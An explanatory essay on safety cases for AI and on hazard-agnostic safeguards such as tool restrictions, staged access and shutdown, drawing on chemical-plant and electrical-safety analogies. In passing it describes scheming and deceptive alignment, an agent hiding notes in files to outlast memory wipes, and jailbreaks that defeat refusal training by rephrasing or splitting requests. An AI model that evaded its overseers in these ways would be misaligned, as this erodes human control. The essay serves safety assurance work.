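# Hazard-agnostic safeguards and the limits of listing every hazard

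## What hazard-agnostic safeguards are and why safety cases use them

A hazard-agnostic safeguard reduces harm without anyone having to know which hazard will cause it. Fuses, blast walls and emergency stop buttons all do this, each up to some limit. For artificial intelligence, these safeguards include limits on a model's capabilities and the tools it can use, isolation from outside networks, gradual release, and the ability to switch a model off or restore an earlier version. They matter for AI safety because the usual argument that a system is safe starts from a list of hazards, and nobody can show that such a list is complete for a general-purpose model.

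### Hazards, risk and the safety case

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the boiling water or the mains current in an electric kettle. The kettle tipping over onto a child is a hazardous event. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. These definitions come from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to writing safety standards, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) restates them for people who work on AI. Hazard identification means listing the hazards before judging the risk. For the kettle, the list would include the boiling water, the steam at the spout, the live parts, and the element that overheats if the kettle boils dry.

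The manufacturer then deals with the entries one by one. A locking lid holds the water in, insulation covers the live parts, and a cut-out switches off the element if it runs dry. The risk that remains is called the residual risk, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it.

A safety case turns that work into an argument that other people can check. The British nuclear industry adopted the practice in 1965, and other industries followed. In 2024 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), following a UK defence standard, defined a safety case as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. It added that nobody could yet build full safety cases for models much more advanced than those of the time. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a case into four parts. The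 scope specifies the setting in which the case holds, the objectives define "safe enough", the arguments connect the objectives to lower-level claims, and the evidence supports those claims.

### Where the completeness claim enters

Feakins and colleagues describe the usual way to build a safety case from hazards. Engineers define the system and its context, then identify its hazards and hazardous events. They eliminate each hazard if they can, and otherwise make the harm less likely or less severe. They record each hazard in a log, which they use in the safety case to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

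Their worked example for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, has a top-level goal that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Two hazardous events sit beneath it: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well while concealing different aims. Controls from development, deployment and later monitoring support the claim that the developer has dealt with each event. The example is only an illustration, but its structure is typical. Controlling these two events rules out catastrophic impact only if nothing else could cause it. That assumption is the completeness claim, and a safety case can depend on it without stating it explicitly.

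A little arithmetic makes the dependence plain. Suppose, as a simplification, that hazards act separately, and that each has a yearly probability *p* of causing harm of average size *s*. The expected harm per year is then:

*R* = (sum of *p* × *s* over the listed hazards) + (sum of *p* × *s* over the unlisted hazards)

A safety case that addresses hazards one by one provides evidence about the first sum. The completeness claim is that the second sum is zero or negligible.

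How close to complete the list of hazards must be depends on the risk target. In a sketch of a safety case for frontier AI, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a chance of one in ten million or more per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. One overlooked hazard with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of causing such an event would exceed that limit tenfold, however good the evidence on everything else. The sketch includes a risk identification report that covers the method used, a taxonomy of risks and outside verification, and the claim that the list is complete depends largely on this report. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that such a case would be sufficient.

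The same step appears in a safety case that a developer has published. Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers examined the argument over three months for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They found three threat models (sabotage of code, of research and of decisions) in narrative form, with no structured hazard log, no sign of a recognised hazard-analysis method and no argument that the three were complete. DeepMind's wider safety framework sorted risks into misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. The reviewers pointed out that this leaves gaps, because a person might misuse a misaligned model, and DeepMind's own researchers had elsewhere named mistakes and multi-agent effects as further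 kinds of risk. The reviewers' contact with DeepMind was limited to a clarification of its top-level claim before the project began and a chance for the company to comment on a draft near the end. They had no access to unpublished hazard analyses, so such analyses may exist.

### Why the list is hard to close

The chemical industry faced this problem long before AI developers did. In *Reducing Unknown Risk*, Lindhout, Kingston-Howlett and colleagues (2020) reviewed the literature on the gap between the accident scenarios that companies foresee and the ones that investigators find after major accidents. The gap arises partly because analysts use one worst case to represent a group of scenarios and overlook smaller, likelier ones. They also look for single failures and miss combinations, and the plant changes after the study is over. The researchers' main conclusion is that safety managers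 can never finish identifying hazards. They also suggest that the gap explains much of a plateau in major accidents in the Netherlands and Belgium, but they did not measure this.

Lindhout and colleagues also separate risks that people know they do not understand from risks they are unaware of. They add that an unknown risk may still be foreseeable, and that chemical companies nearly always face partly unknown risks and neglect the part they could know. An unidentified hazard, one that nobody had listed when the safety decision was made, may therefore have been impossible to find or missed because the search was inadequate.

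An analyst has less to work from when looking for hazards in a general-purpose model. According to Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, classical assurance relies on a design that behaves as specified and on evidence that covers all the hazards. Developers of large models train them on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and find out afterwards what they can do, rather than specifying the behaviour line by line. Some weaknesses came to light only in tests that resembled real deployment. One was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Further training or new tools can change the model's behaviour again. If a firm builds on another company's model, that company may also update it without notice, which can make the firm's hazard list out of date.

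The uses are open-ended as well. A kettle maker can assume that people will mostly boil water, but a developer who opens a model to the public has to consider what very large numbers of people might try, including people who mean harm. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, judge the available methods for anticipating misuse to be immature, and report that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. Assessors also often examine a model early in its life, while many of the serious harms arise only after other companies have built it into products that large numbers of people use. Records of past incidents are of limited help because many of the databases depend on voluntary reports, which may favour events that drew publicity over the most likely or most severe ones.

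Developers' published methods for finding hazards have been loose. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, read the safety frameworks of several leading companies and found workshops, expert exercises, internal discussions and forecasting, but no description of a systematic method. One framework graded in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored zero for identifying unknown risks because it described no open-ended testing, by staff or outsiders, for new kinds of risk before deployment. That is a single provider, and a company may do more than it writes down. Ziosi and colleagues found that many companies' frameworks concentrate on a model's capabilities and tendencies, and cover less systematically its affordances, the things a system is able and permitted to do in its setting.

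### How far a systematic method helps

Mylius argues that without a systematic method, nobody can be highly certain that they have found every significant risk. He proposes Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers already use in aviation, rail, the car industry and defence. STPA defines a hazard as a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions, which differs slightly from Guide 51's definition. The analysis has four stages.

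Mylius tried the method on an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, inside an AI company. The agent could read and write code and browse the web, and the worry was that it would leak the company's secrets. In the first stage, the analyst lists the losses to avoid and the hazards that lead to them. Mylius listed 18 hazards and followed up one, the agent sending sensitive data outside the company. In the second, the analyst maps who controls what, including people and teams as well as software. In the third, the analyst asks how each control action could be unsafe if somebody omits it, does it incorrectly, does it at the wrong time or continues it for the wrong length of time. For example, the security team might shut down the deployment too late. In the fourth, the analyst looks for causes, and Mylius identified commercial pressure to finish a project and security staff who lack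 the authority to insist. Another branch of the analysis produced a scenario in which the agent hides notes to itself in files it is allowed to edit, so that the notes survive when the system wipes its memory.

A brainstorm could easily miss findings like these. The method also has some field evidence. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, identified defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But the four questions only cover controls that are already on the map, and the losses and hazards at the top are inputs. The demonstration assumes that an existing threat model supplied all 18. Later stages may suggest new kinds of risk, as Mylius expects, but the procedure gives the analyst no way to confirm that the first list is complete. He recommends STPA for better coverage and for checking existing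 safety cases, which is a more modest claim than saying it finds every hazard.

The open-problems review by Ziosi and colleagues helps to separate the gaps that diligence could fix from those it could not. They class the neglect of misuse and of affordances as shortcomings in implementation, because organisations fail to do what is broadly agreed they should. They class complex interactions, unknown risks and unprecedented events as challenges to established risk management itself, because existing techniques capture them poorly. They also repeat a warning that taxonomies of AI risk, though useful for reducing blind spots, can give a misleading sense of completeness.

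### The substitution argument

If listing hazards does not bring the second sum to zero, a developer can try to make it small in other ways. The kettle already has two safeguards that do this. The fuse in its plug cuts the supply when the current is too high, whether the cause is a worn cable, a spill or a fault that nobody imagined. Its small tank limits how much hot water any accident can release.

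Larger systems have their own versions of these safeguards. Plant operators can keep less hazardous material or energy on site, so less can escape. A capability ceiling limits how capable a model may be, using a test score, the computing power used in training or another general measure. Restricted tools and permissions prevent an agent from doing things its task does not require, such as sending email or running code. Containment puts barriers between a system or an organism and whatever it could harm. Structural engineers add a design margin, which is strength beyond what the analysis calls for, and state it as a ratio called a safety factor. Staged access gives the system to a small group first and to larger groups later. Shutdown stops a system that is misbehaving, and rollback returns it to an earlier version or state.

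A safety case can use these measures to do without the completeness claim. The reasoning, which may be called the substitution argument, runs as follows:

1. Some safeguards reduce harm whatever hazard causes it.
2. Enough of these safeguards together keep the total harm from the system at an acceptable level.
3. Therefore the hazard list does not have to be complete for the system to be acceptably safe.

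The first premise is about individual safeguards, and an engineer can support it by showing how one of them works. The second is about a total, and it needs a bound, which is an upper limit on a stated quantity, such as harm per event, that holds under stated conditions. Evidence for one premise is not yet evidence for the other. For example, a working fuse does not prevent scalds, so showing how the fuse works does not establish a bound on the total.

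People can mean two things by the conclusion. In the strong version, the safeguards replace the list, so a developer who has bounded the total harm may identify hazards only roughly or not at all, because the bound covers both listed and unlisted hazards. Lindhout and colleagues include a similar idea among the unsettled questions of process safety. They ask whether resilience engineering, which means designing plants and organisations to absorb disturbances and recover from them, can simply cover any uncontrolled risk. In the weak version, the developer still searches for hazards as thoroughly as possible and gives each one its own safeguard, and the hazard-agnostic measures cover what the search missed.

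Under the strong version, the kettle could go on sale with a fuse, a small tank and no hazard analysis. Under the weak version, it would also have the locking lid, the insulation and the cut-out. The strong version bounds the whole of *R* in one step, so its evidence has to cover the worst hazard the system could present. The weak version leaves the first sum to the ordinary case and uses the safeguards to limit the second, so it needs some reason to believe that the missed hazards are of a kind the safeguards can limit.

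## Writing down what each safeguard limits

The substitution argument requires a bound on total harm, which a list of safeguards does not provide. The developer first has to state what each safeguard limits and by how much. Splitting the expected harm into factors makes this easier, because most safeguards act on only one or two of them.

### The harm formula

For a hazard that is present in a system, the expected harm depends on five quantities:

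- *N*, exposures per day: the number of occasions each day on which the hazard could cause harm. For an AI agent, each session with a user can count as one exposure.
- *q*, the chance of a harmful event per exposure.
- *h*, the harm per event, in whatever unit the safety case uses, such as deaths, money or hours of lost work.
- *T*, days until stopped: the time from the start of the harmful behaviour until somebody ends it. It consists of the detection latency, which is the time until somebody recognises the behaviour, and the time it then takes to act.
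- *A*, the harm that continues after the stop. A thief can go on using a stolen password long after the company has switched off the system that leaked it.

The expected harm *H* is then:

*H* = *N* × *q* × *h* × *T* + *A*

*N* times *q* is the number of harmful events per day. Multiplying by *h* converts those events into harm, and multiplying by *T* gives the total over all the days. *A* is outside the product because stopping the system does not end that harm, although *A* may be larger if more events happened before the stop. If *p* is the yearly chance that the hazard is present, *H* replaces *s* in the earlier formula for *R*.

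Reliability engineers at Google use a similar formula to rank the risks to online services. In *Know thy enemy*, Brown adds the average time to detect a failure to the average time to repair it, then multiplies by the number of failures per year and the share of users affected. If a service fails five times a year, each failure takes 30 minutes to notice and 90 to repair, and a fifth of users lose access, the expected loss is 120 minutes a year. The formula has no *A*, because downtime ends when the service returns. Brown warns that the result is only as accurate as the estimates used, which often come from intuition, and suggests aiming to get each one within a factor of ten.

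Some conditions change a factor for many failures at once. Google Cloud advises engineers to record these conditions separately from individual risks. For example, repairs take longer when responders have no written instructions, and detection takes longer when there are no alerts. Fixing either condition shortens *T* for listed failures and may also shorten it for unlisted ones.

Researchers have built similar formulas for AI. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues estimate the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks from the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that every step of an attack succeeds, and the damage per success. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) adds a separate term for the conditions of release, so a model's expected harm can change when more people can use it. Both methods rely on listed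 pathways to harm. Murray and colleagues ask experts to estimate the values, with benchmark scores as a guide, but experts cannot do this for a pathway that nobody has described.

### A coding agent with no safeguards

An invented example gives the factors some numbers. A company offers a coding agent that reads, writes and runs code in its customers' software projects. Its 20,000 users run a total of 100,000 sessions a day. An unidentified fault in the agent harms 1 session in 50,000. The example doesn't specify the fault because a hazard-agnostic safeguard has to work without that information.

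With no safeguards, the factors are:

- *N* = 100,000 sessions a day
- *q* = 1/50,000
- *h* = 1 harmed session, used as the unit of harm
- *T* = no limit, because nobody is looking for the fault
- *A* = not yet counted, because nobody has stopped the agent

The fault therefore harms an average of 2 sessions a day, or 60 in 30 days and 730 in a year. A typical user, who runs five sessions a day, has about a 1 in 27 chance of at least one harmed session in a year.

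Ordinary testing could easily miss this fault. If the company had run 10,000 realistic test sessions before release, it would have had about an 18% chance of triggering the fault at least once. For a 95% chance, it would have needed about 150,000 sessions, equivalent to a day and a half of live use. Somebody would still have had to recognise the harm when it happened.

### Using the formula for a hazard nobody has listed

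The company in the example does not know that the fault exists, let alone that *q* is 1 in 50,000. With no evidence about *q*, the only safe upper limit is 1, which would mean 100,000 harmed sessions a day instead of 2.

Testing can lower that limit. If 10,000 sessions pass without harm, then by a standard statistical rule *q* is below about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, which means fewer than about 30 harmed sessions a day. But this assumes that the test sessions are a fair sample of real use and that the testers would have noticed any harm. To bound the harm from unlisted hazards, the developer therefore has to rely largely on limiting *N*, *h*, *T* and *A*, which does not require estimating how likely an unknown fault is to cause harm.

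Nuclear engineers met the same problem decades ago. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, an American assessment of the risk of nuclear accidents, objected that the list of possible accidents is infinite, while any analysis of it is finite. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, accepted the point and proposed adding a category called "other" for every scenario that nobody had thought of. Analysts could then ask what probability to give this category. They always know that none of its scenarios has happened yet, because they would otherwise have listed it. That evidence is stronger for a type of machine with a long operating record than for a model released last month. Hazard-agnostic safeguards instead limit how much harm anything in the category could do.

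Kaplan and Garrick also objected to defining risk as probability times consequence, since this treats a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as equal. In the coding example, 730 users might each lose an hour of work in a year, while a different fault might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying 730,000 hours. The expected harm is 730 hours in both cases, but few people would consider the risks equal. Kaplan and Garrick preferred a curve that gives the probability of exceeding each level of damage. A safety case that uses the harm formula should at least record the largest *h* the safeguards allow, as well as the average, because a bound on harm per event has to hold for the worst event.

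Multiplying averages can also mislead when the factors rise and fall together. Suppose half of all faults do 1 unit of harm a day and last one day, while the other half do 9 units a day and last nine days. Multiplying the average harm of 5 units a day by the average duration of 5 days gives 25 units per fault, but the true average is 41. The same error occurs if the most harmful faults are also the hardest to notice, as a silent data leak might be.

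The formula also assumes that harm comes in separate events. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method covers diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects, such as disruption of the labour market, and the harm formula has the same limitation.

### Three kinds of dependence on foresight

A safeguard can limit a factor and still depend on somebody having anticipated something about the hazard. The kettle has an example of each kind of dependence:

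- **Limit only.** The small tank caps the amount of hot water that can escape. This holds whatever caused the accident, so the designer needs no foresight beyond the physical limit itself. In software, the equivalent is a logical limit, such as a cap on the number of sessions.
- **Route.** The insulation protects the user because the designer knew where a hand might touch a live part. It does not protect someone who pushes a fork into the socket.
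- **Signs.** The cut-out switches off the element when it gets too hot. The designer had to know that temperature was the thing to measure, and a fault that produces no extra heat will not trigger it.

A reviewer can test for these dependencies by imagining a hazard that is missing from the list, then asking whether the safeguard would still work if the harm travelled by a path nobody had mapped, and whether it would still work if the monitors showed nothing unusual until the harm was done. The tank passes both tests, but insulation fails the first and the cut-out fails the second.

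Even with a safeguard that only sets a limit, someone has to choose the right quantity to limit. The kettle's tank has no effect on electric shocks, and a spending cap on an AI agent limits how much money it can waste but not how much data it can leak.

Stating what a safeguard limits is easier in injury prevention than in AI. In 1973 William Haddon published ten strategies for preventing injuries, which sort safeguards by how they interrupt the harm. *Tools to Assess and Reduce Injury Risk (Part 1)* explains that the strategies rest on the premise that most injuries come from energy reaching the body in amounts it cannot absorb. The strategies include reducing the amount of the hazard, preventing its release, putting a barrier in the way and countering the damage afterwards. Runyan and Baker's *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage* reprints Haddon's examples of separating people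 from energy in space or time, such as pavements, lightning rods and power lines placed out of reach. Nobody has found a quantity comparable to energy for AI. Leaked secrets, bad medical advice and deleted files have no common unit that a designer could cap, so limiting one may do little to limit the others.

### Testing each safeguard

Most tables of AI safeguards are organized by hazard. For example, a table in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) pairs each hazard with ways to reduce it, and lists safety classifiers, rollback and shutdown for physical or psychological harm to users. This layout suits known hazards, but it does not show which of those three safeguards would still work against an unknown hazard. The table below is organized by safeguard instead.

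| Safeguard | Factor limited | Condition for the limit to hold | What must have been foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability ceiling | *h*, and *q* for harms that take skill | The general measure tracks the abilities that matter, and nobody adds to them later | Nothing to set the ceiling. Route: how ability leads to harm, to claim that the ceiling limits harm |
| Restricted tools and permissions | *q* and *h* for actions that need the missing tool or permission | Something outside the model enforces the restriction, and no other tool has the same effect | Route: other ways to achieve the same effect |
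| Containment | *h* and *A* outside the barrier | The barrier holds on every path out | Route: all the paths out |
| Staged access | *N* | The company enforces the cap on users or sessions | Nothing for the cap. Signs: what to look for before admitting more users |
| Shutdown | *T* | Somebody recognises the harm, may order a stop, and has a stop that works | Signs: what should trigger the stop. Nothing for a fixed time limit |
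| Rollback | *T*, and the reversible part of *A* | An earlier version without the fault exists, and backups cover what changed | Signs: when to go back. Route: what to back up |

A capability ceiling is based on the idea that a less able model can do less damage in one bad session. It doesn't change *N* or *T*, and it does little about harms that take no skill, such as deleting the wrong folder. Measured capability may also be loosely related to harm. Murray and colleagues point out that capability is only a source of risk, and that benchmarks measure it imperfectly.

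A ceiling on training compute does not require a list of dangerous subjects, unlike the methods that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, calls capability limitation in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025). These methods include filtering dangerous material out of the training data and making a model unlearn it afterwards. The Forum notes that a model may still work out dangerous knowledge by combining harmless material, and that users can supply missing knowledge in a prompt or through further training.

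Restricting tools removes whole classes of action. Lee and colleagues give the examples of a system that cannot send direct commands to industrial equipment and one that can run only approved tools. The restriction doesn't change the number of sessions, the time it takes to stop the system, or the harm done through the remaining tools. A good list of permitted actions is easier to write than a good list of forbidden ones, because knowledge of the task is easier to obtain than knowledge of the hazards. The developer still has to check whether the remaining tools can substitute for the missing ones. For example, an agent with no email tool may still be able to send email if it can run code on a machine with internet access.

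Containment limits how far harm spreads, but does not affect *N*, *T*, or what happens inside the barrier. This matters for a coding agent because the customer's project has to be inside the barrier for the agent to work on it. People can also carry the agent's code out through the barrier, as when a programmer copies it into another system.

Staged access directly caps *N*. The Forum describes a sequence that might begin with verified business customers, continue with researchers and end with the public. Staging does not change *q* or *h* for each session that takes place, so an early user is no safer than a later one. A small first group also does not shorten *T* by itself. The company has to find the fault before it widens access, which requires some idea of what the fault would look like.

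Shutdown acts on *T* and has no effect on harm already done or on *A*. Deciding to press the switch takes foresight, even though the switch works without it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives detection as one reason an off switch may not be enough, along with systems that run in many places and people's dependence on them. It also matters what happens when a system stops halfway through a task. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of methods for validating AI agents, identifies a recurring gap in specifying how an agent should stop safely, defer a decision or hand over to a person when its goals are unclear or someone is interfering with it.

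Two variants depend less on signs. A fixed time limit ends an agent's run whether or not anyone has noticed a problem, and the Forum lists such limits among the controls on autonomous operation. A developer can also define the range of behaviour it has tested and stop the system when it leaves that range. Lee and colleagues describe safety claims of this type. This approach may catch faults that nobody listed, but only if they affect something the developer chose to measure.

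Rollback can apply to the model or to the data that the agent changed. Going back to an earlier model shortens *T* only if the fault arrived with a later update. Restoring data reduces *A* only if the harm is reversible, so it helps with a deleted file but not with a leaked secret.

A developer can justify multiplying the effects of several of these safeguards together only if the safeguards fail independently, which needs a separate check.

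### Why output filters and refusal training are hazard-specific

Developers also rely on output filters, which block harmful material a model produces, and on refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Both can sound hazard-agnostic. For example, the Forum describes a filter that is a language model instructed to answer whether a text contains harmful content, without naming any hazard.

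A language model used as a filter identifies harm using associations learned in training. Other filters use explicit categories. The Forum's examples include Google's ShieldGemma, which makes separate predictions for different types of harm, Meta's Llama Guard, which uses a taxonomy that the customer can adapt, and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which learn from written rules about permitted and restricted content. For refusal training, developers collect requests that the model should decline, such as requests for bomb-making instructions, or write principles for it to follow. In the terms used above, these safeguards depend on signs, mostly of harms that somebody had already described.

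Newer filters for agents cover more, but they also start from categories. *AgentDoG* (2026) presents a system that diagnoses unsafe behaviour in agents using a taxonomy of failures. Some of its categories, such as taking a high-stakes action without the user's clear consent, are broad and would apply to many different causes, but the developers still wrote them in advance. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, describes current filters as narrowly focused on preventing specific outputs and calls for research on more holistic ones.

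Lee and colleagues classify these measures differently. They count the model's own refusals as an intrinsic limit on its capability, and group filters with restricted tools as limits imposed by design. This is useful for recording where a restriction operates. But it puts a disconnected network cable in the same group as a text filter, even though only the filter has to recognise the harm.

Models learn more than the examples they see, which is the best argument for treating these methods as general. A model trained to refuse a hundred kinds of dangerous request will probably refuse some requests of a kind it never saw. A safety case can reasonably mention this benefit, but it does not provide a bound. Developers measure refusals and filter accuracy on harms they can describe, so the results are evidence about listed hazards. Even against those hazards, the protection can be fragile. The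 Forum reports that attackers have got past refusal training by rephrasing a request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps, and that a few dozen harmful training examples can sometimes undo it.

A fault like the one in the coding agent may not involve a harmful request. If a customer asks for a routine change to a program, the agent has no reason to refuse, and its output looks like ordinary code. Some filters do inspect code. Meta's CodeShield, for example, searches for known types of insecure code, such as weak cryptography. If the agent's fault produces one of those, the filter may catch it, but a new kind of error would probably get through.

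## Limiting hazardous material and energy at the source

Filters and refusal training protect only against harms they can detect. A limit on how much dangerous material or energy a system holds does not depend on detection, so it is a good test of how far a safeguard can work regardless of what goes wrong. Chemical engineers call their version inherently safer design, which means removing or reducing a hazard instead of adding equipment and procedures to control it.

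### The explosion at Flixborough

On 1 June 1974 an explosion wrecked a chemical works near the English village of Flixborough, killing 28 people on the site and damaging 1,821 houses. The works made an ingredient of nylon, and one step was reacting cyclohexane, a liquid similar to petrol, with air. The official inquiry's report, *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), describes a chain of reactors running at 155°C and nearly ten times atmospheric pressure. Each pass through the chain converted only about 6% of the cyclohexane. The plant sent the rest round again, so it had to put about 17 tonnes through the reactors to convert one tonne.

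Two months before the explosion, staff had found a crack in one of the six reactors. They removed the reactor and joined its neighbours with a temporary pipe. Their only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor, and nobody calculated whether the pipe and its flexible joints could withstand the forces on them. When the assembly gave way, it left two openings 28 inches across. The liquid was about 75°C above its normal boiling point (*Flixborough 50 Years On*, The Chemical Engineer), so it turned at once to vapour, which drifted across the works and caught fire. That article puts the release at 10 to 15 tonnes, while Edwards (2014), in *How to Make Process Plants Inherently Safer*, gives 40 tons. The inquiry estimated that the blast was equivalent to 15 to 45 tons of TNT.

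After 70 days of hearings, the inquiry still had to choose between improbable explanations. Some experts argued that a smaller pipe nearby had burst first and caused a minor explosion that brought down the temporary pipe. The inquiry rejected this and concluded that the temporary pipe had failed by itself, under conditions that made failure possible but unlikely. Engineers have since proposed other causes, including a reaction between hot cyclohexane and water that had settled in a reactor, and The National Archives' *Flixborough, 1 June 1974* describes the debate as continuing. In all these accounts, the same hot liquid escaped and exploded.

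### Kletz's answer

Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the large British chemical company ICI, argued that the explosion did so much damage because the process was inefficient and the plant therefore held a large amount of hazardous liquid (Flavell-While, *Trevor Kletz*). In a December 1977 lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", he asked whether plants needed such large quantities of flammable or toxic material and such high temperatures and pressures. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2012), he asked designers to make a low inventory (the amount of material a plant holds) one of their aims, because they had usually accepted whatever amount the design called for. He did not want to ban large inventories, though.

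Engineers now group the methods under four headings:

- Minimise: hold less of the hazardous material. One American plant used to bring in tank-cars of methyl isocyanate, the toxic chemical that killed at least 3,000 people at Bhopal in India in 1984. Edwards reports that it now makes the chemical on site, uses it immediately and never has more than a few pounds.
- Substitute: use a less hazardous material. Water-based paint removes the fire hazard of paint made with solvents.
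- Moderate: use the material in a safer form or under milder conditions. Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, describes a plant that replaced pure ammonia with a 28% solution in water, which shortened the reach of a hazardous cloud by a factor of up to 10.
- Simplify: remove unnecessary complexity, so that people have fewer chances to make a mistake.

In the harm formula, minimising, substituting and moderating mostly reduce *h*, the harm per event. Simplifying mostly reduces *q*, the chance of an event.

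Bhopal shows why engineers prefer these methods to added protection. The plant had a scrubber to clean escaping gas and a pipe to carry gas to a flare for burning. On the night of the leak, the scrubber was not running, and workers had removed the corroded pipe for replacement. A small inventory limits a leak even when such equipment is out of service, and someone can enlarge it only by changing the process or adding storage. The chemical at Bhopal was an intermediate, a substance made in one step and consumed in the next. Kletz observed in *Inherently Safer Plants* that such stocks were convenient to keep but not essential.

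Many plants cannot eliminate the hazard entirely. Petrol is useful because it burns, so a refinery cannot remove the fire hazard of its product, but it can keep less petrol in each vessel.

### How a smaller inventory limits the harm

Kletz's ideal was to use so little of a hazardous material that "it hardly matters if it all leaks out". The Flixborough figures show roughly how little that is.

Burning a tonne of cyclohexane releases about ten times as much energy as exploding a tonne of TNT, but only part of that energy goes into a blast. If no more than 1 tonne could have escaped, the blast could not have exceeded about 10 tonnes of TNT, which is below the lowest estimate for the actual explosion, and it would probably have been much smaller. The bound holds whether the cause is a badly designed pipe, a cracked reactor or a surge in pressure, so the engineer who sets it does not have to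 know which of these will happen. It also does not depend on the published estimates of the release, which disagree.

The bound holds only if no more than the tonne can escape. Flixborough also had 330,000 gallons of cyclohexane in storage, or nearly 1,200 tonnes. A designer who made the reactors smaller would have to show that pumps could not keep feeding a leak from the storage tanks. The inquiry considered suggestions for automatic cut-off valves and thought they might help in some plants but might add more danger than they removed in others. A cut-off valve also has to detect the leak, so a bound that relies on one depends partly on signs of a leak.

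To limit deaths, a safety case has to specify where people will be as well as limit the energy of an explosion. By a standard rule of thumb, the distance at which an explosion does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of its energy, so an explosion one-tenth the size does the same damage at a little under half the distance. The nearest villages were about half a mile from the works. That reduction would have confined the damage they suffered to within a quarter of a mile, where there were mainly fields. But 18 of the 28 people who died were in the control room, close to the reactors, and a much smaller explosion might still have killed them.

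The designer must also know which material to minimise. Hendershot describes a plant where a heated pipe burst one weekend after more than 20 years of the same routine. Investigators first suspected simple overpressure, but laboratory work revealed a decomposition reaction that nobody had known about. Water in the waste liquid promoted the reaction, and a faulty steam controller had overheated the pipe. Little material escaped, and nobody was hurt because the building was empty. The company then applied the minimising principle by removing water from as many vessels as it could, but before the accident no one had a reason to treat water as the hazardous ingredient.

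Limits on energy can sometimes cover such gaps. A plant can heat a vessel with steam that is never hot enough to overpressurise it, instead of using hotter steam and relying on a controller. Heating alone then cannot make the contents hotter than the steam, even if the controls fail. The limit does not cover heat that the contents generate themselves, as in the burst pipe.

### Energy limits in electrical equipment

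Electrical engineers can often measure more directly what they are limiting. IEC 62368-1, an international safety standard for audio, video, computing and communications equipment, sorts energy sources into three classes by what they can do to a person. Someone may feel a class 1 source, but it should not hurt, and an ordinary user may touch it without a safeguard. A class 2 source can cause pain but is unlikely to injure, and the standard calls for a safeguard against it. A class 3 source can injure, and the standard calls for a double or reinforced safeguard.

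A steady direct-current supply of up to 60 volts falls within class 1 for electric shock. This limit protects someone who touches a bare contact, whether because the case cracked, a child was curious or a repair was careless.

However, the class applies to one kind of harm at a time. A 12-volt supply that can deliver 200 watts is class 1 for shock, but it has enough power to be class 3 for starting a fire. A 3-volt coin battery is also harmless to touch, but if a child swallows it, the current can cause severe chemical burns in the throat within hours. The standard has separate requirements to make the battery hard for a child to remove. Somebody had to learn about the injury before those requirements could be written, because it could not be predicted from the voltage limit.

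### Circuits too weak to ignite a gas

Places where flammable gas may be present, such as mines and refineries, need a stricter kind of limit. A broken wire or loose contact can make a spark that ignites the gas. An intrinsically safe circuit has too little energy available for a spark to do this. According to AIChE's account, Kletz first called his own approach "intrinsically safer" and later changed the word to "inherently" to avoid confusion with this equipment.

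The international standard for these circuits is IEC 60079-11. A typical design puts a barrier between the power supply and the hazardous area. One component in the barrier caps the voltage and another caps the current. The designer also limits the capacitors and coils in the circuit, because they store energy and can release it suddenly in a spark. Long cables store energy too, so they count towards the limit. The standard also restricts surface temperatures, since a hot component can ignite gas without a spark.

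These limits must hold even when parts fail, except at the lowest level of protection, which covers normal operation only. The highest level requires the circuit to remain safe with any two of the faults that the standard tells assessors to count, and the next level requires safety with any one. This approach is useful when foresight is incomplete, because the assessor looks for the worst combination of faults without having to predict which will occur. However, even the highest level does not cover a third fault, and the standard allows assessors to assume that certain well-made parts will not fail in certain ways.

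A short calculation shows how the limit depends on the gas. The energy stored in a capacitor is:

*E* = ½ × *C* × *V*²

*C* is the capacitance in farads and *V* the voltage. For a capacitor of 1 microfarad (one-millionth of a farad) at 20 volts:

*E* = ½ × 0.000001 × 20² = 0.0002 joules, or 0.2 millijoules

The minimum ignition energy of a gas is the energy of the smallest spark that ignites its most easily ignited mixture with air in a laboratory test. Commonly quoted values are about 0.28 millijoules for methane and about 0.02 millijoules for hydrogen. The capacitor stores about 70% of the energy needed to ignite methane, so even a spark that discharged it completely would be too weak. The same circuit could cause an explosion in hydrogen, because the capacitor stores about ten times the energy needed to ignite that gas.

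To get below the hydrogen figure, the designer could keep the 20 volts and cut the capacitor to less than 0.1 microfarads, or keep the capacitor and cut the voltage to about 6 volts. Stored energy rises with the square of the voltage, so at 40 volts the original capacitor would store 0.8 millijoules, enough to ignite methane as well.

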